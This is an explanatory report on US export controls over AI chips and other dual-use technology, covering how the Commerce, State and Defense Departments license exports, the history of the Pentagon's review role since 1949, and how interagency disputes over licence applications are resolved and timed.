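# US export controls on advanced chips and dual-use technology, and the Defense Department's role in licensing them

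## What are export controls on dual-use technology, and who runs them?

Export controls are legal limits on sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries, or to foreign companies and people. The United States applies them to weapons and to a much larger range of civilian technology that a foreign military could use. A company may need a government licence to export a controlled item. The Commerce Department decides on applications for civilian technology after the Defense, State and Energy Departments have had a chance to review them. The State Department decides on applications for weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, which introduces the rules for civilian technology, states that only "a relatively small percentage" of exports under those rules require a licence application.

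Advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) often do. For example, a US company might want to sell several thousand of the AI chips it designs to a data centre operator abroad. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images on screens. GPUs also suit training and running AI models because they do many simple calculations at once. Next to each processor are stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are memory chips piled on top of one another and wired closely to the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. The company probably sends its design files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The H200, an AI chip designed by the US company Nvidia, is made in Taiwan, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service,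 Congress's research staff.

### Two legal tracks

The company's lawyers first have to work out which of two legal systems covers the chip. Munitions items are weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List. The State Department licenses them under section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act, through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, does not apply its own rules to anything that State controls exclusively in this way.

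A dual-use item is a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses the export of these items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). AI chips are dual-use because the GPU that runs a bank's customer service software could also help an army sort satellite images, without any change to the hardware. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the government's particular concern that advanced semiconductors could help China develop military systems that run on AI. A civilian buyer in China is less reassuring than one elsewhere because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to turn commercial advances to military use.

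"Dual-use" is a loose term, because BIS also controls some purely civilian goods and some purely military ones that State does not think worth keeping on its own list. Giovanna Cinelli, an export control lawyer, gives the example of fasteners for stealth applications in testimony to a congressional advisory commission (Cinelli (2024), in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*). During the Obama administration, officials moved many less sensitive military parts from the Munitions List to Commerce, which put them in a new "600 series". Between 2010 and 2018, State's yearly caseload fell by 56.2 percent while BIS processed 54.6 percent more licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Certain firearms also moved from State to Commerce in March 2020.

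Congress passed ECRA in August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation law. Its predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had expired repeatedly, and presidents used emergency powers to run the dual-use controls from 1994 until 2018, except for one ten-month stretch. ECRA has no expiry date. In July 2025 the introductory part of the EAR still named the 1979 Act as the main authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that one of ECRA's stated purposes is to restrict exports of goods and technology that would add substantially to another state's military strength. Under ECRA, the President must control exports of dual-use items by Americans and foreigners, as well as what Americans do anywhere in the world to support such things as missiles, chemical weapons and foreign military or intelligence services.

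The Secretary of Commerce handles most of the daily work and must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Together they keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign parties that threaten US security or foreign policy. Commerce can require licences, attach conditions to them, and suspend or revoke them. It must refuse an export that would significantly harm the US defence industrial base, and it may not charge a fee in connection with an application. The fee ban became awkward once the government began collecting a 25 percent tariff on certain chips bound for China.

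Congress set other aims in the same statute, and they sometimes conflict. The President is to keep the United States ahead in science and manufacturing, strengthen its industrial base, and seek other governments' cooperation. A chip sale abroad can help fund the next generation of US chips but also strengthen a rival. Congress also told Commerce to set up a way to assess whether foreign suppliers offer a comparable product in sufficient quantity, because if they do, a US firm refused a licence would lose the sale and the buyer could get a similar product elsewhere.

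Congress said little about the role of other departments in licensing. It required "the participation of appropriate Federal agencies" and added, as a non-binding opinion, that the process should be consistent with Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995. That order and BIS's own regulations therefore set the detailed procedure for the Defense Department's review of a Commerce licence, and a president could rewrite much of it without a new statute.

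### What counts as an export

Shipping the chips from the United States to the data centre is an export in the ordinary sense. The legal definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers any shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", so emailing the chip's design files to an engineer abroad is also an export.

The chips remain under US jurisdiction after they arrive. If the operator later sells them to a company in a third country, the sale is a reexport. Handing them to another company in the same country, or putting them to a different use there, is an in-country transfer. Either can require a separate US licence, even when no American is involved.

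An export can also happen without anything leaving the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country, even in an oral briefing, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This is an everyday concern for a chip designer with an international workforce, because showing a colleague a file may require a licence. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals are exempt, according to *Deemed Exports* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4 percent of all the applications it received. About 44 percent of the 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service.

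### Whether the sale needs a licence

The answer depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The company checks the item against the Commerce Control List. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* sets out the list's ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, with electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), a technical description and the reasons for control. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 means electronics and the A means equipment and components. Whether a chip belongs there depends on its computing performance, and BIS has revised the thresholds several times.

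Any item under BIS's jurisdiction that the list does not describe falls into a residual class called EAR99. Cinelli's examples range from safety pins to gesture recognition software. Companies can usually export EAR99 items without a licence unless the buyer or use is forbidden. Misclassifying an item makes every later decision about it unreliable. Cinelli finds that misclassification and failure to recognise a sanctioned party are the two most common mistakes in BIS's civil enforcement cases.

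After finding the ECCN, the company looks up the destination. BIS publishes a Country Chart, which shows the reasons for control that apply to each country, and also sorts countries into groups. The most important group for AI chips is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. An arms embargo is far narrower than the near-total trade embargo on Cuba, and much ordinary US trade with China needs no licence.

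Even where the chart shows a licence requirement, a licence exception may remove it. An exception is a standing permission that the exporter can use without applying, if the sale meets all its terms. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, eases shipments of many listed items to close allies, but the foreign buyer must first confirm in writing that it understands the terms and will keep to them. The exporter bears the risk of misreading an exception.

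Licence requirements also depend on the customer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that it reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exports to a listed party need a licence even if the same product could go to another firm in the same country without one. For some parties, BIS requires a licence for everything down to EAR99 goods, and for others only for certain items. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is the best-known name on the list.

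The chips in the example may go from the Taiwanese foundry to the data centre without entering the United States, but BIS can still claim jurisdiction over a foreign-made product on either of two grounds. The first is its US content. The usual threshold is more than 25 percent controlled US content, with stricter limits for some destinations and some military parts, according to *Subject to the EAR*, a guide from the training firm Learn Export Compliance. The second is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. The national security version of the rule applies if the product comes from specified US technology or software, or from a plant that depends on it, and is going to a specified country. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm using US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the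 Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Because advanced foundries everywhere use some American tools, the rule applies very widely. By 2024 BIS was using it together with new memory controls to cover South Korean firms operating in China.

### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

BIS publishes in advance how favourably officials will view each kind of licence application, and much of the argument over chips for China has been about this.

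Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them strong reason to approve it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. That is close to true for many applicants, but the law still allows approval. Cinelli points out that BIS sometimes approves such applications, for example by limiting how the buyer may use the item, shortening the life of the licence, or requiring regular reports. Under a presumption of approval, which is common for sales to allies, officials start from approval but can refuse if they see a security problem.

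In a case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption of approval or denial. They consider whether the specific export to that buyer is consistent with US national security and foreign policy.

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China under a presumption of denial. On 15 January it moved chips within certain technical limits, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X, to case-by-case review, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States tests them first. Exporters still need a licence, but a Defense Department official who opposes a sale can no longer cite a published presumption of denial and has to argue from the facts of the application. Applications can still fail because the new policy has strict criteria of its own.

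### The agencies

BIS writes the dual-use rules, issues the licences, checks on foreign buyers and investigates violations. The Reagan administration separated these functions from Commerce's export promotion office in 1985. The bureau is small for the work it does, with 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024 by GAO's count. The branch that handles licensing and regulations had 218 of them, one more than in 2013.

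The Defense Department reviews licence applications through its Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), which receives dual-use cases from Commerce and munitions cases from State. The State Department licenses munitions items and reviews applications to Commerce for their effect on foreign policy. The Energy Department also reviews applications to Commerce, particularly for nuclear uses, and has separate controls on nuclear technology. Each department makes its own recommendation on a Commerce application, and disagreements go up through a series of interagency committees. Outside this review process, the Treasury Department runs economic sanctions, and the Justice and Homeland Security Departments handle criminal enforcement.

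Two name changes make recent official documents harder to read. The administration has called the Defense Department the "Department of War" since September 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents, as Mills reported in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. An official text about exports of "SI" technology therefore concerns the same systems as before, not machines that surpass human ability, which is what "superintelligence" usually means. Agencies have been inconsistent in using the new term, and Giella found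 both terms on the State Department's web page for Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain.

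## Why does the Defense Department review exports of civilian technology?

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies expected to face an opponent with more soldiers and tanks. In 1952 NATO decided to prioritize the quality of its forces over their size, which made Western security depend on a lead in technology. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, point out that this also committed the allies to keeping technology away from the Soviet bloc, because a lead disappears if the other side can buy the same machines. The Defense Department took an interest in civilian technology because many of those machines were civilian. It gained the legal right to see export licence applications later, in stages.

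### One adviser among several

Section 4 of the U.S. Congress' *Export Control Act of 1949* (1949), passed that February, required officials deciding what to control to seek "information and advice" from other departments. Defense could give its opinion, like other departments, but it had no statutory right to examine individual license applications for another 25 years.

Also in 1949, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris. Its members kept a common list of strategic goods that they would not sell to Communist countries without the committee's consent. By the 1970s, the members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom was an informal arrangement, but in 1951 Congress helped enforce it by threatening to cut off economic aid to countries that let controlled goods reach the Communist bloc. The United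 States also controlled many items that CoCom did not. These extra controls cost American firms little while they had a near-monopoly on advanced technology, but much more once European and Japanese firms could offer the same products.

### The Bucy report and the 1979 Act

The Defense Department first gained a statutory right of review in 1974, when Congress told the licensing office to send it applications for exports to Communist countries. Two years later, a task force of industry executives and officials, led by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, advised the department on what to look for. The task force's report for the Defense Science Board, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), argued that officials spent too much effort on finished products, because a rival gained far more from learning how to design and manufacture a product than from buying one.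 The rival could use that knowledge to make further advances, and the seller could never take it back.

The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology, from complete, ready-to-run factories at the top to trade exhibits at the bottom. It also singled out "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes a production line otherwise made up of general-purpose tools. Manufacturing know-how mattered especially in semiconductors, and today's controls on chipmaking tools follow much the same reasoning.

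The task force wanted officials to judge finished products by what they could do, and to give less weight to how the buyer said they would be used. It expected most commercial sales to pass this test quickly. Buying AI chips such as GPUs does not teach the buyer how to make them, but thousands of them provide computing power that a military can use immediately. The current controls on AI chips therefore draw more on the task force's test for products than on its main argument, which was about know-how.

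Bucy's group also urged Defense to take the lead in setting policy, even though Commerce issued the licences. Congress endorsed the emphasis on know-how in the Export Administration Act of 1979. That December, Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan using trucks from the Kama River plant, a complete factory that Western companies had built.

Section 10(g) of the 1979 Act let the Secretary of Defense recommend directly to the President that an export be refused. Commerce had to notify Defense of certain applications, and Defense then had 30 days to make such a recommendation. Commerce could not issue the licence until the President had had time to decide. A president who overruled Defense had to explain the decision to Congress. But the section covered exports to "any country to which exports are controlled for national security purposes", and the two departments soon disagreed about which countries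 those were.

### DTSA and the quarrel over friendly countries

At first both departments took the phrase to mean Communist countries. In 1981 Defense began to argue that it covered nearly every country, because a buyer in a neutral or allied country could pass a computer on to the Soviet Union. Commerce objected, but that September the two departments agreed that Defense could review certain computer-related applications for most non-Communist destinations, according to *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing* (Sawchak, 1988). Defense had a week to ask for the file and 22 days to make a recommendation, or it lost the right to comment.

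The Senate then tried to write this wider review into law, but the House refused. President Reagan ended the deadlock in January 1985 with a classified directive that let Defense review high-technology exports to 15 non-Communist countries, among them Austria, India, Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland. Congress left section 10(g) unchanged, so Defense's much wider role depended on the President's authority and had no clear basis in statute.

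The department acquired a permanent staff for the work at about the same time. In 1985, Congress required Defense to have a national security control office, which became the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA). Wallerstein and Snyder credit the initiative largely to Richard Perle, an assistant secretary and the administration's main advocate of tighter controls. According to DTSA's *Who We Are*, the office's original job was to "review and oppose" technology transfers that the Soviet Union sought for its military. Senator Jake Garn hoped it would offset what he called a "natural pro-trade bias" at Commerce.

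Defense could now object to many more sales, but its objections often failed. Sawchak cites a 1986 GAO study of twelve days' worth of cases, in which Commerce overrode about two-thirds of Defense's recommendations to refuse a licence. The auditors said the departments disagreed because Commerce looked for a specific problem with a shipment, while Defense opposed whole classes of shipment, such as those to buyers who dealt regularly with China. A joint steering group meant to settle such disputes had largely stopped working.

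In September 1986, IBM's German subsidiary applied to sell a mainframe with five-year-old technology to Transnautic, a West German shipping firm with a Soviet majority owner. Defense opposed the sale, but Commerce approved it in June 1987 without telling Defense. IBM still lost the sale, because Transnautic had already ordered an equivalent Japanese-made machine from another American company. Transnautic got that machine after Commerce approved the other company's application by mistake, without any Defense review.

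Critics in Congress said that Defense added little but delay. A Commerce official put the average delay at 20 days in 1985. Representative Don Bonker reported that, in more than two years and 30,000 applications, Defense had only once supplied information that Commerce could not have found elsewhere. That is a serious criticism if Defense's role is to gather facts, but a weaker one if its role is to judge the same facts with military risk in mind. Perle's defence was closer to the second view. He told senators that the gains from freer trade were "minuscule" compared with the extra military spending it would force on the United States.

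A National Academy of Sciences panel published an estimate in 1987 that export controls had cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. The panel also cited Defense Department studies on the benefits of the controls, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. According to those studies, free access to the controlled technology would have saved the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year and forced the United States to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence. The first estimate depends on guesses about lost sales and the second on guesses about Soviet weapons programmes, so comparing them does little to settle the dispute over the controls.

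### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The panel's report had created some momentum for looser controls. Two months later, news of an illegal sale to the Soviet Union stopped it.

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed in 1981 to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape ship propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls and software. The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, and the machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. CoCom's rules barred the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. These machines had nine, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a two-axis model for civilian work.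 King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also records the sale of four smaller machines in 1983, disguised as drilling equipment.

Navies track submarines partly by the noise of their propellers, and smoother blades are quieter. According to some accounts, the Toshiba machines made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range that mostly reflects how little anyone knew. American officials contradicted one another on whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Toshiba's claim that the Soviets already had the technology from French equipment was self-serving but not absurd. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines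 with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

The sale probably helped the Soviet navy, but the evidence does not show by how much. Its political effect is much clearer. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and serious talk of liberalisation ended for the rest of Reagan's presidency. In the 1988 trade law, the House gave up its attempt to limit Defense's reviews to exports to Communist countries. But Congress did shorten Defense's review to 20 days and drop the requirement that a president explain overruling Defense.

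### The settlement of 1995

CoCom and DTSA had been designed to counter the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991. CoCom closed in March 1994. The 1979 Act lapsed later that year, and the controls then depended on emergency powers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, gives no member a veto over another's sales, so Washington lost its formal means of blocking an ally's export.

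President Clinton settled the long-running dispute between the departments in December 1995 with Executive Order 12981. The order, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, gave Defense, State and Energy each the authority to review "any export license application" submitted to Commerce, whatever the destination. Defense had won the argument it began in 1981. In return, Commerce kept the power to make the final determination, subject to appeal, and every application had to be resolved or sent to the President within 90 days. Defense could no longer hold up a case indefinitely by asking for more information and then taking its time to study it, a tactic exporters had complained of in the 1980s.

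### Computers that outgrew their limits

The Defense Department's right to review applications matters only when the rules require companies to apply. In the 1990s, officials controlled exports of powerful computers using a single measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from the design of the processors. Companies needed a licence to export computers above a set limit, but usually not for those below it.

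Ordinary computers kept getting fast enough to need an export licence. In October 1995 Clinton set the limit at 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Exporters had to judge whether a buyer was military or civilian. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded by requiring companies to give notice before selling machines between the two limits to that group of countries. Defense and the other reviewing departments could then examine sales they would not otherwise have seen, and if any of them objected within ten days, the company had to apply for a licence.

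That gain did not last, because the government kept raising the limits. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS for both military and civilian buyers, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1995. Each increase was reasonable because processors had become cheap and widely available, and a buyer could link many small computers to do the work of a large one. Keeping the limit fixed would have restricted ordinary office equipment, but raising it exempted machines that had recently counted as supercomputers. BIS has the same problem with AI chips, since any fixed performance threshold covers a different share of the market each year.

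### Satellites go back to State

In 1996 Clinton transferred the licensing of commercial communications satellites from State to Commerce, which pleased American manufacturers that wanted to use cheap Chinese rockets. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral had crashed just after lift-off. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another satellite maker, reviewed China's investigation of the crash, and their findings reached the Chinese without a licence. The worry was that advice on space rockets also helps improve ballistic missiles, because the two share much of their technology.

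A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that the companies had given China information useful for its missiles. Congress had already passed a defence authorisation law in October 1998 that returned commercial satellites to the Munitions List from March 1999. The law also required Defense to monitor launches in countries such as China, at the exporter's expense. Dual-use licences had not guaranteed that Defense monitors would be present. But every part designed for a satellite, even a bolt or bracket, now counted as a munitions item, and European manufacturers began to advertise satellites free of American parts.

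### A Defense Secretary asks for looser rules

Such complaints eventually persuaded the Pentagon. In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed replacing the divided system with one control list, one licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. Jim Hursch, a DTSA official, said Gates backed the changes "for national security reasons", according to *Official Explains Need for Export-control Reform*, from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The reformers wanted allied forces to share equipment more easily, foreign manufacturers to stop designing American parts out of their products, and officials to spend their time on the riskiest sales.

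The single agency was never created. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017) notes that the Obama administration made no specific proposal for one. Officials concentrated on the lists. In a 2012 speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kevin Wolf, who ran the Commerce side of the work, said they chose items for the "600 series" by asking whether each was inherently military, whether it gave the United States a critical advantage, and whether the government already routinely approved its export to close allies. Commerce regained control over exports of most commercial satellites in 2014, although Congress kept a ban on exporting them to China.

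Defense still had a say over the many items transferred. DTSA helped sort the lists, and the 1995 order let it review applications for the items that moved. But Defense no longer saw many routine sales to friendly governments, because a licence exception now covered them and exporters didn't have to apply.

In 2018, Congress passed ECRA, which gave Defense a part in identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need new controls and repealed most of the 1979 Act, including section 10(g). Defense can now review far more applications than it could in 1979, but it no longer has a statutory right to take its objections to the President.

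## What happens to a licence application, step by step?

The Defense Department can still take an objection to the President, but only at the end of the procedure set out in Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995). The version used in practice is BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a part of the EAR that adds some detail on what exporters must do and when.

Suppose the lawyers for the company that wants to sell AI chips to a data centre operator abroad have concluded that the sale needs a licence.

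### The first 39 days

The processing period starts when BIS registers the application, which means an official enters it into the bureau's electronic licensing system. If faults in the application prevent this and BIS cannot reach the company to correct them, BIS returns the application unregistered.

BIS has nine days after registration to complete its initial review. Licensing officers check the classification, ask for missing documents and assess the item, its intended use and the reliability of everyone involved, taking into account any intelligence about them. If the sale needs no licence, they return the application and say so. They can also approve it themselves or tell the company that they intend to refuse it.

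Under the regulation, BIS is to decide applications without other agencies "to the maximum extent possible", although Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Each agency can give BIS a "delegation of authority" for the kinds of application it does not want to see. BIS sends the rest to all the reviewing agencies at once. Defense is mostly concerned with encryption and with items that BIS controls for national security or regional stability.

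The reviewing agencies have 10 days to tell BIS what information is missing and 30 days from the referral to make a recommendation. If an application concerns missiles, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, or remote sensing spacecraft, their officials can first meet in a specialist group chaired by the State Department.

A reviewing agency, such as Defense, that wants BIS to refuse a licence must give its reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. If it does not do so within the 30 days, the rules treat it as having no objection to whatever BIS decides.

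### What an agency can recommend

Agencies can recommend approval, approval with conditions, refusal, or returning the application without action. They recommend returning an application when it has errors or lacks information. The company can correct it and file again, but BIS treats the corrected version as a new application, so the review period starts over.

Reviewing officials told GAO that licence conditions take considerable effort to write and are critical to reducing security risks. Defense officials also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after they were agreed in the Operating Committee, the first body to hear disputes. They found out only when they looked up the old licences as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said that some of the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made and that others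 concerned items or uses outside the application. Even if those reasons were right in each case, an agency that agreed to a sale because of a condition would want to know that it had been removed. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation that BIS consult the agencies before removing conditions.

If BIS decides to refuse a licence, it must tell the company within five days, explain why as far as security allows, and describe any changes that might make the application acceptable. The company has 20 days to respond. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS tells the company by then that the decision has changed. The company then has another 45 days to appeal.

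### When the clock stops

An application must be resolved or sent to the President within 90 calendar days of registration, but many delays do not count towards that limit. The clock stops while the company answers questions, and it can stop while the company considers proposed conditions or renegotiates the sale after a notice of intended refusal.

The processing clock also stops for a pre-licence check, in which officials verify that the foreign buyer is genuine and reliable. Officials must request the check within five days of deciding they need it, and report the results within five days of finishing. These checks are rare. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 54, compared with 1,786 checks after shipment.

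Other pauses depend on foreign governments or Congress. Officials may need a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the item, or may have to consult the members of an international export control arrangement. For certain sensitive exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria, the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS issues a licence. Applications for satellite launches also pause until Defense approves a plan to control what technology the launch might reveal.

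### When the agencies disagree

If the agencies disagree on an application, it goes to successively higher committees. The time limits add up to 90 days if everyone uses all the time allowed and nothing pauses the count.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handling | BIS | 9 days | 9 |
| Agency review | Each agency makes its own recommendation | 30 days | 39 |
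| Operating Committee | The chair, after hearing four agencies | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP) | Majority vote of political officials | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of cabinet secretaries | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | The President | 5 days to appeal, no limit on the decision | 90 |

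The Operating Committee has members from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA can attend but not vote. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair, a civil servant. The chair hears the four agencies and then decides alone, and does not have to follow a three-to-one majority. The regulation gives the chair 14 days, although BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes this as an average.

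In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 until June 2021, compares the chair to a neutral judge. Kim says the chair applies existing rules to the facts, and an agency that dislikes the result should try to change the rules. The arrangement also stops any one agency from dominating. Kim was arguing against a 2021 proposal in Congress that would have let a single agency's view prevail, and so had an interest in defending the chair's role. Kim also reports that the vast majority of the chair's recent decisions followed unanimous recommendations. If so, many cases reach the committee for reasons other than firm disagreement among the agencies.

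Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO that they sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute process, because BIS then shares more information. BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that only a limited number of staff at Defense and Energy can use.

Any agency that disagrees with the Operating Committee chair's decision can appeal to the ACEP within five days. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the appeal. The ACEP's members are officials at about assistant secretary level, and Commerce's assistant secretary for export administration chairs it. The executive order has no rule for a tied vote, but Kim explains that a tie leaves the Operating Committee chair's decision in place.

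The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, which is chaired by the Secretary of Commerce and also includes the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. A secretary can send a deputy but nobody more junior. The head of the appealing agency must make the appeal in writing, and must write again to appeal from the Board to the President.

The Operating Committee itself votes on applications for a few technologies. *Executive Order 13020* (Clinton, 1996) required a majority vote on commercial communications satellites and on "hot-section" technology, which covers the hottest parts of aircraft engines. Both were moving from State's control to Commerce's, and Clinton told Congress that a vote would ensure full attention to national security and foreign policy. ECRA added emerging and foundational technologies in 2018, but the U.S. Code provides only that the committee "may"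 decide these matters by majority vote.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Export Dispute Resolution Act*, would change "may" to "shall" and extend voting to cases involving countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, which would presumably include China. The chair would decide only if there were no majority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 in favour of the bill on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

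According to Kim, about 1 percent of applications reach the Operating Committee, and 5 to 10 percent of the committee's decisions go on to the ACEP. Cases rarely reach the Review Board. At 2023 volumes, these rates would mean roughly 380 cases a year at the Operating Committee and between 19 and 38 at the ACEP. The true numbers may be higher, because Kim was describing the traditional pattern, and by 2021 the committees were already receiving many more cases under new rules on Huawei and military buyers.

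The company can give the chair information in person at an open session. Afterwards it learns the decision but not what each agency argued.

### A dispute from start to finish

Suppose the chip company applies to sell 4,000 chips to an operator in a friendly country. Defense believes one of the operator's customers works for a Chinese military laboratory and recommends refusing the licence. Commerce, State and Energy would approve the sale with conditions on who may use the chips. Everyone takes the full time allowed, and nothing pauses the deadlines.

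Defense must submit its reasons by day 39. The chair must decide by day 53, and could side with Defense if the evidence about the customer meets the regulation's standard for refusal. In this case the chair finds the evidence weak and approves the sale with conditions. Defense has until day 58 to appeal, and if it does, the approval is not yet final.

The Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP) votes by day 69. If nobody has changed position, Defense loses by three votes to one. If it persuades State, the vote is two to two and the chair's approval stands. To stop the sale at this level, Defense has to win over two of the other three agencies.

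The same rule would have helped Defense if the chair had refused the licence. The agencies that favoured the sale would then have needed three votes to reverse the refusal, and Defense would have needed only one ally to keep it in place. The chair's decision is therefore very important, even though a higher body can overturn it.

If the Secretary of Defense loses at the ACEP, the Secretary has until day 74 to appeal to the Review Board, which votes by day 85. If the Secretary loses again, a letter of appeal must reach the President by day 90, but the President has no deadline for deciding.

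Defense can therefore delay this sale for 51 days past the date its recommendation was due, plus however long the President takes, and can make three other cabinet secretaries deal with the case. Without allies or a sympathetic chair, though, it cannot make anyone below the President refuse the licence. Since each appeal needs a more senior signature, Defense probably has to save its appeals for the sales that worry it most. The possibility of an appeal may also help it bargain, if the other agencies would rather accept tighter conditions than spend another month on the case.

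### How many applications, and how long they take

BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023, which GAO calculates was 53 percent more than in 2013. The number of positions in its licensing and regulations branch hardly changed, so applications per position rose from roughly 114 to 174. BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal year 2023, after an average of 38 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

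Since then BIS has processed fewer applications and taken longer over them. It processed about 30,500 in calendar year 2025, in an average of 62 days, according to its annual report. BIS calls this expeditious and points out that the average is well under 90 days despite a 43-day government shutdown late in the year.

BIS began pausing many licence reviews around 5 February 2025, shortly after the new administration took office. "I've never seen them stop like this," an industry official with more than twenty years' experience told Export Compliance Daily (*BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review*, 2025). Transport Topics reports that the pause lasted months. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also links the slower pace to staff turnover and the shutdown.

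In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the bureau's leadership, comparing an average of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023. That comparison leaves out 2024, when the average was already 60 days by BIS's count. On those figures, nearly all of the increase came before the change of administration.

But the average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. An application that has sat untouched for a year isn't counted, so the backlog can grow while the average stays steady. Surveys of exporters suggest that this has happened. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with complaints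 were probably more likely to reply. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found some applications pending for one to two years. The council's members do business with China, where reviews are likely to be slowest, but most of them said comparable licences had taken one to three months before this administration.

In the 1980s exporters complained mainly about delays at Defense. In the council's survey, 47 percent of companies thought that agencies such as DTSA and the Energy Department largely kept to their procedures and timelines, while 30 percent thought the same of BIS. Delays also vary by case. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia's H200 chips for China, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

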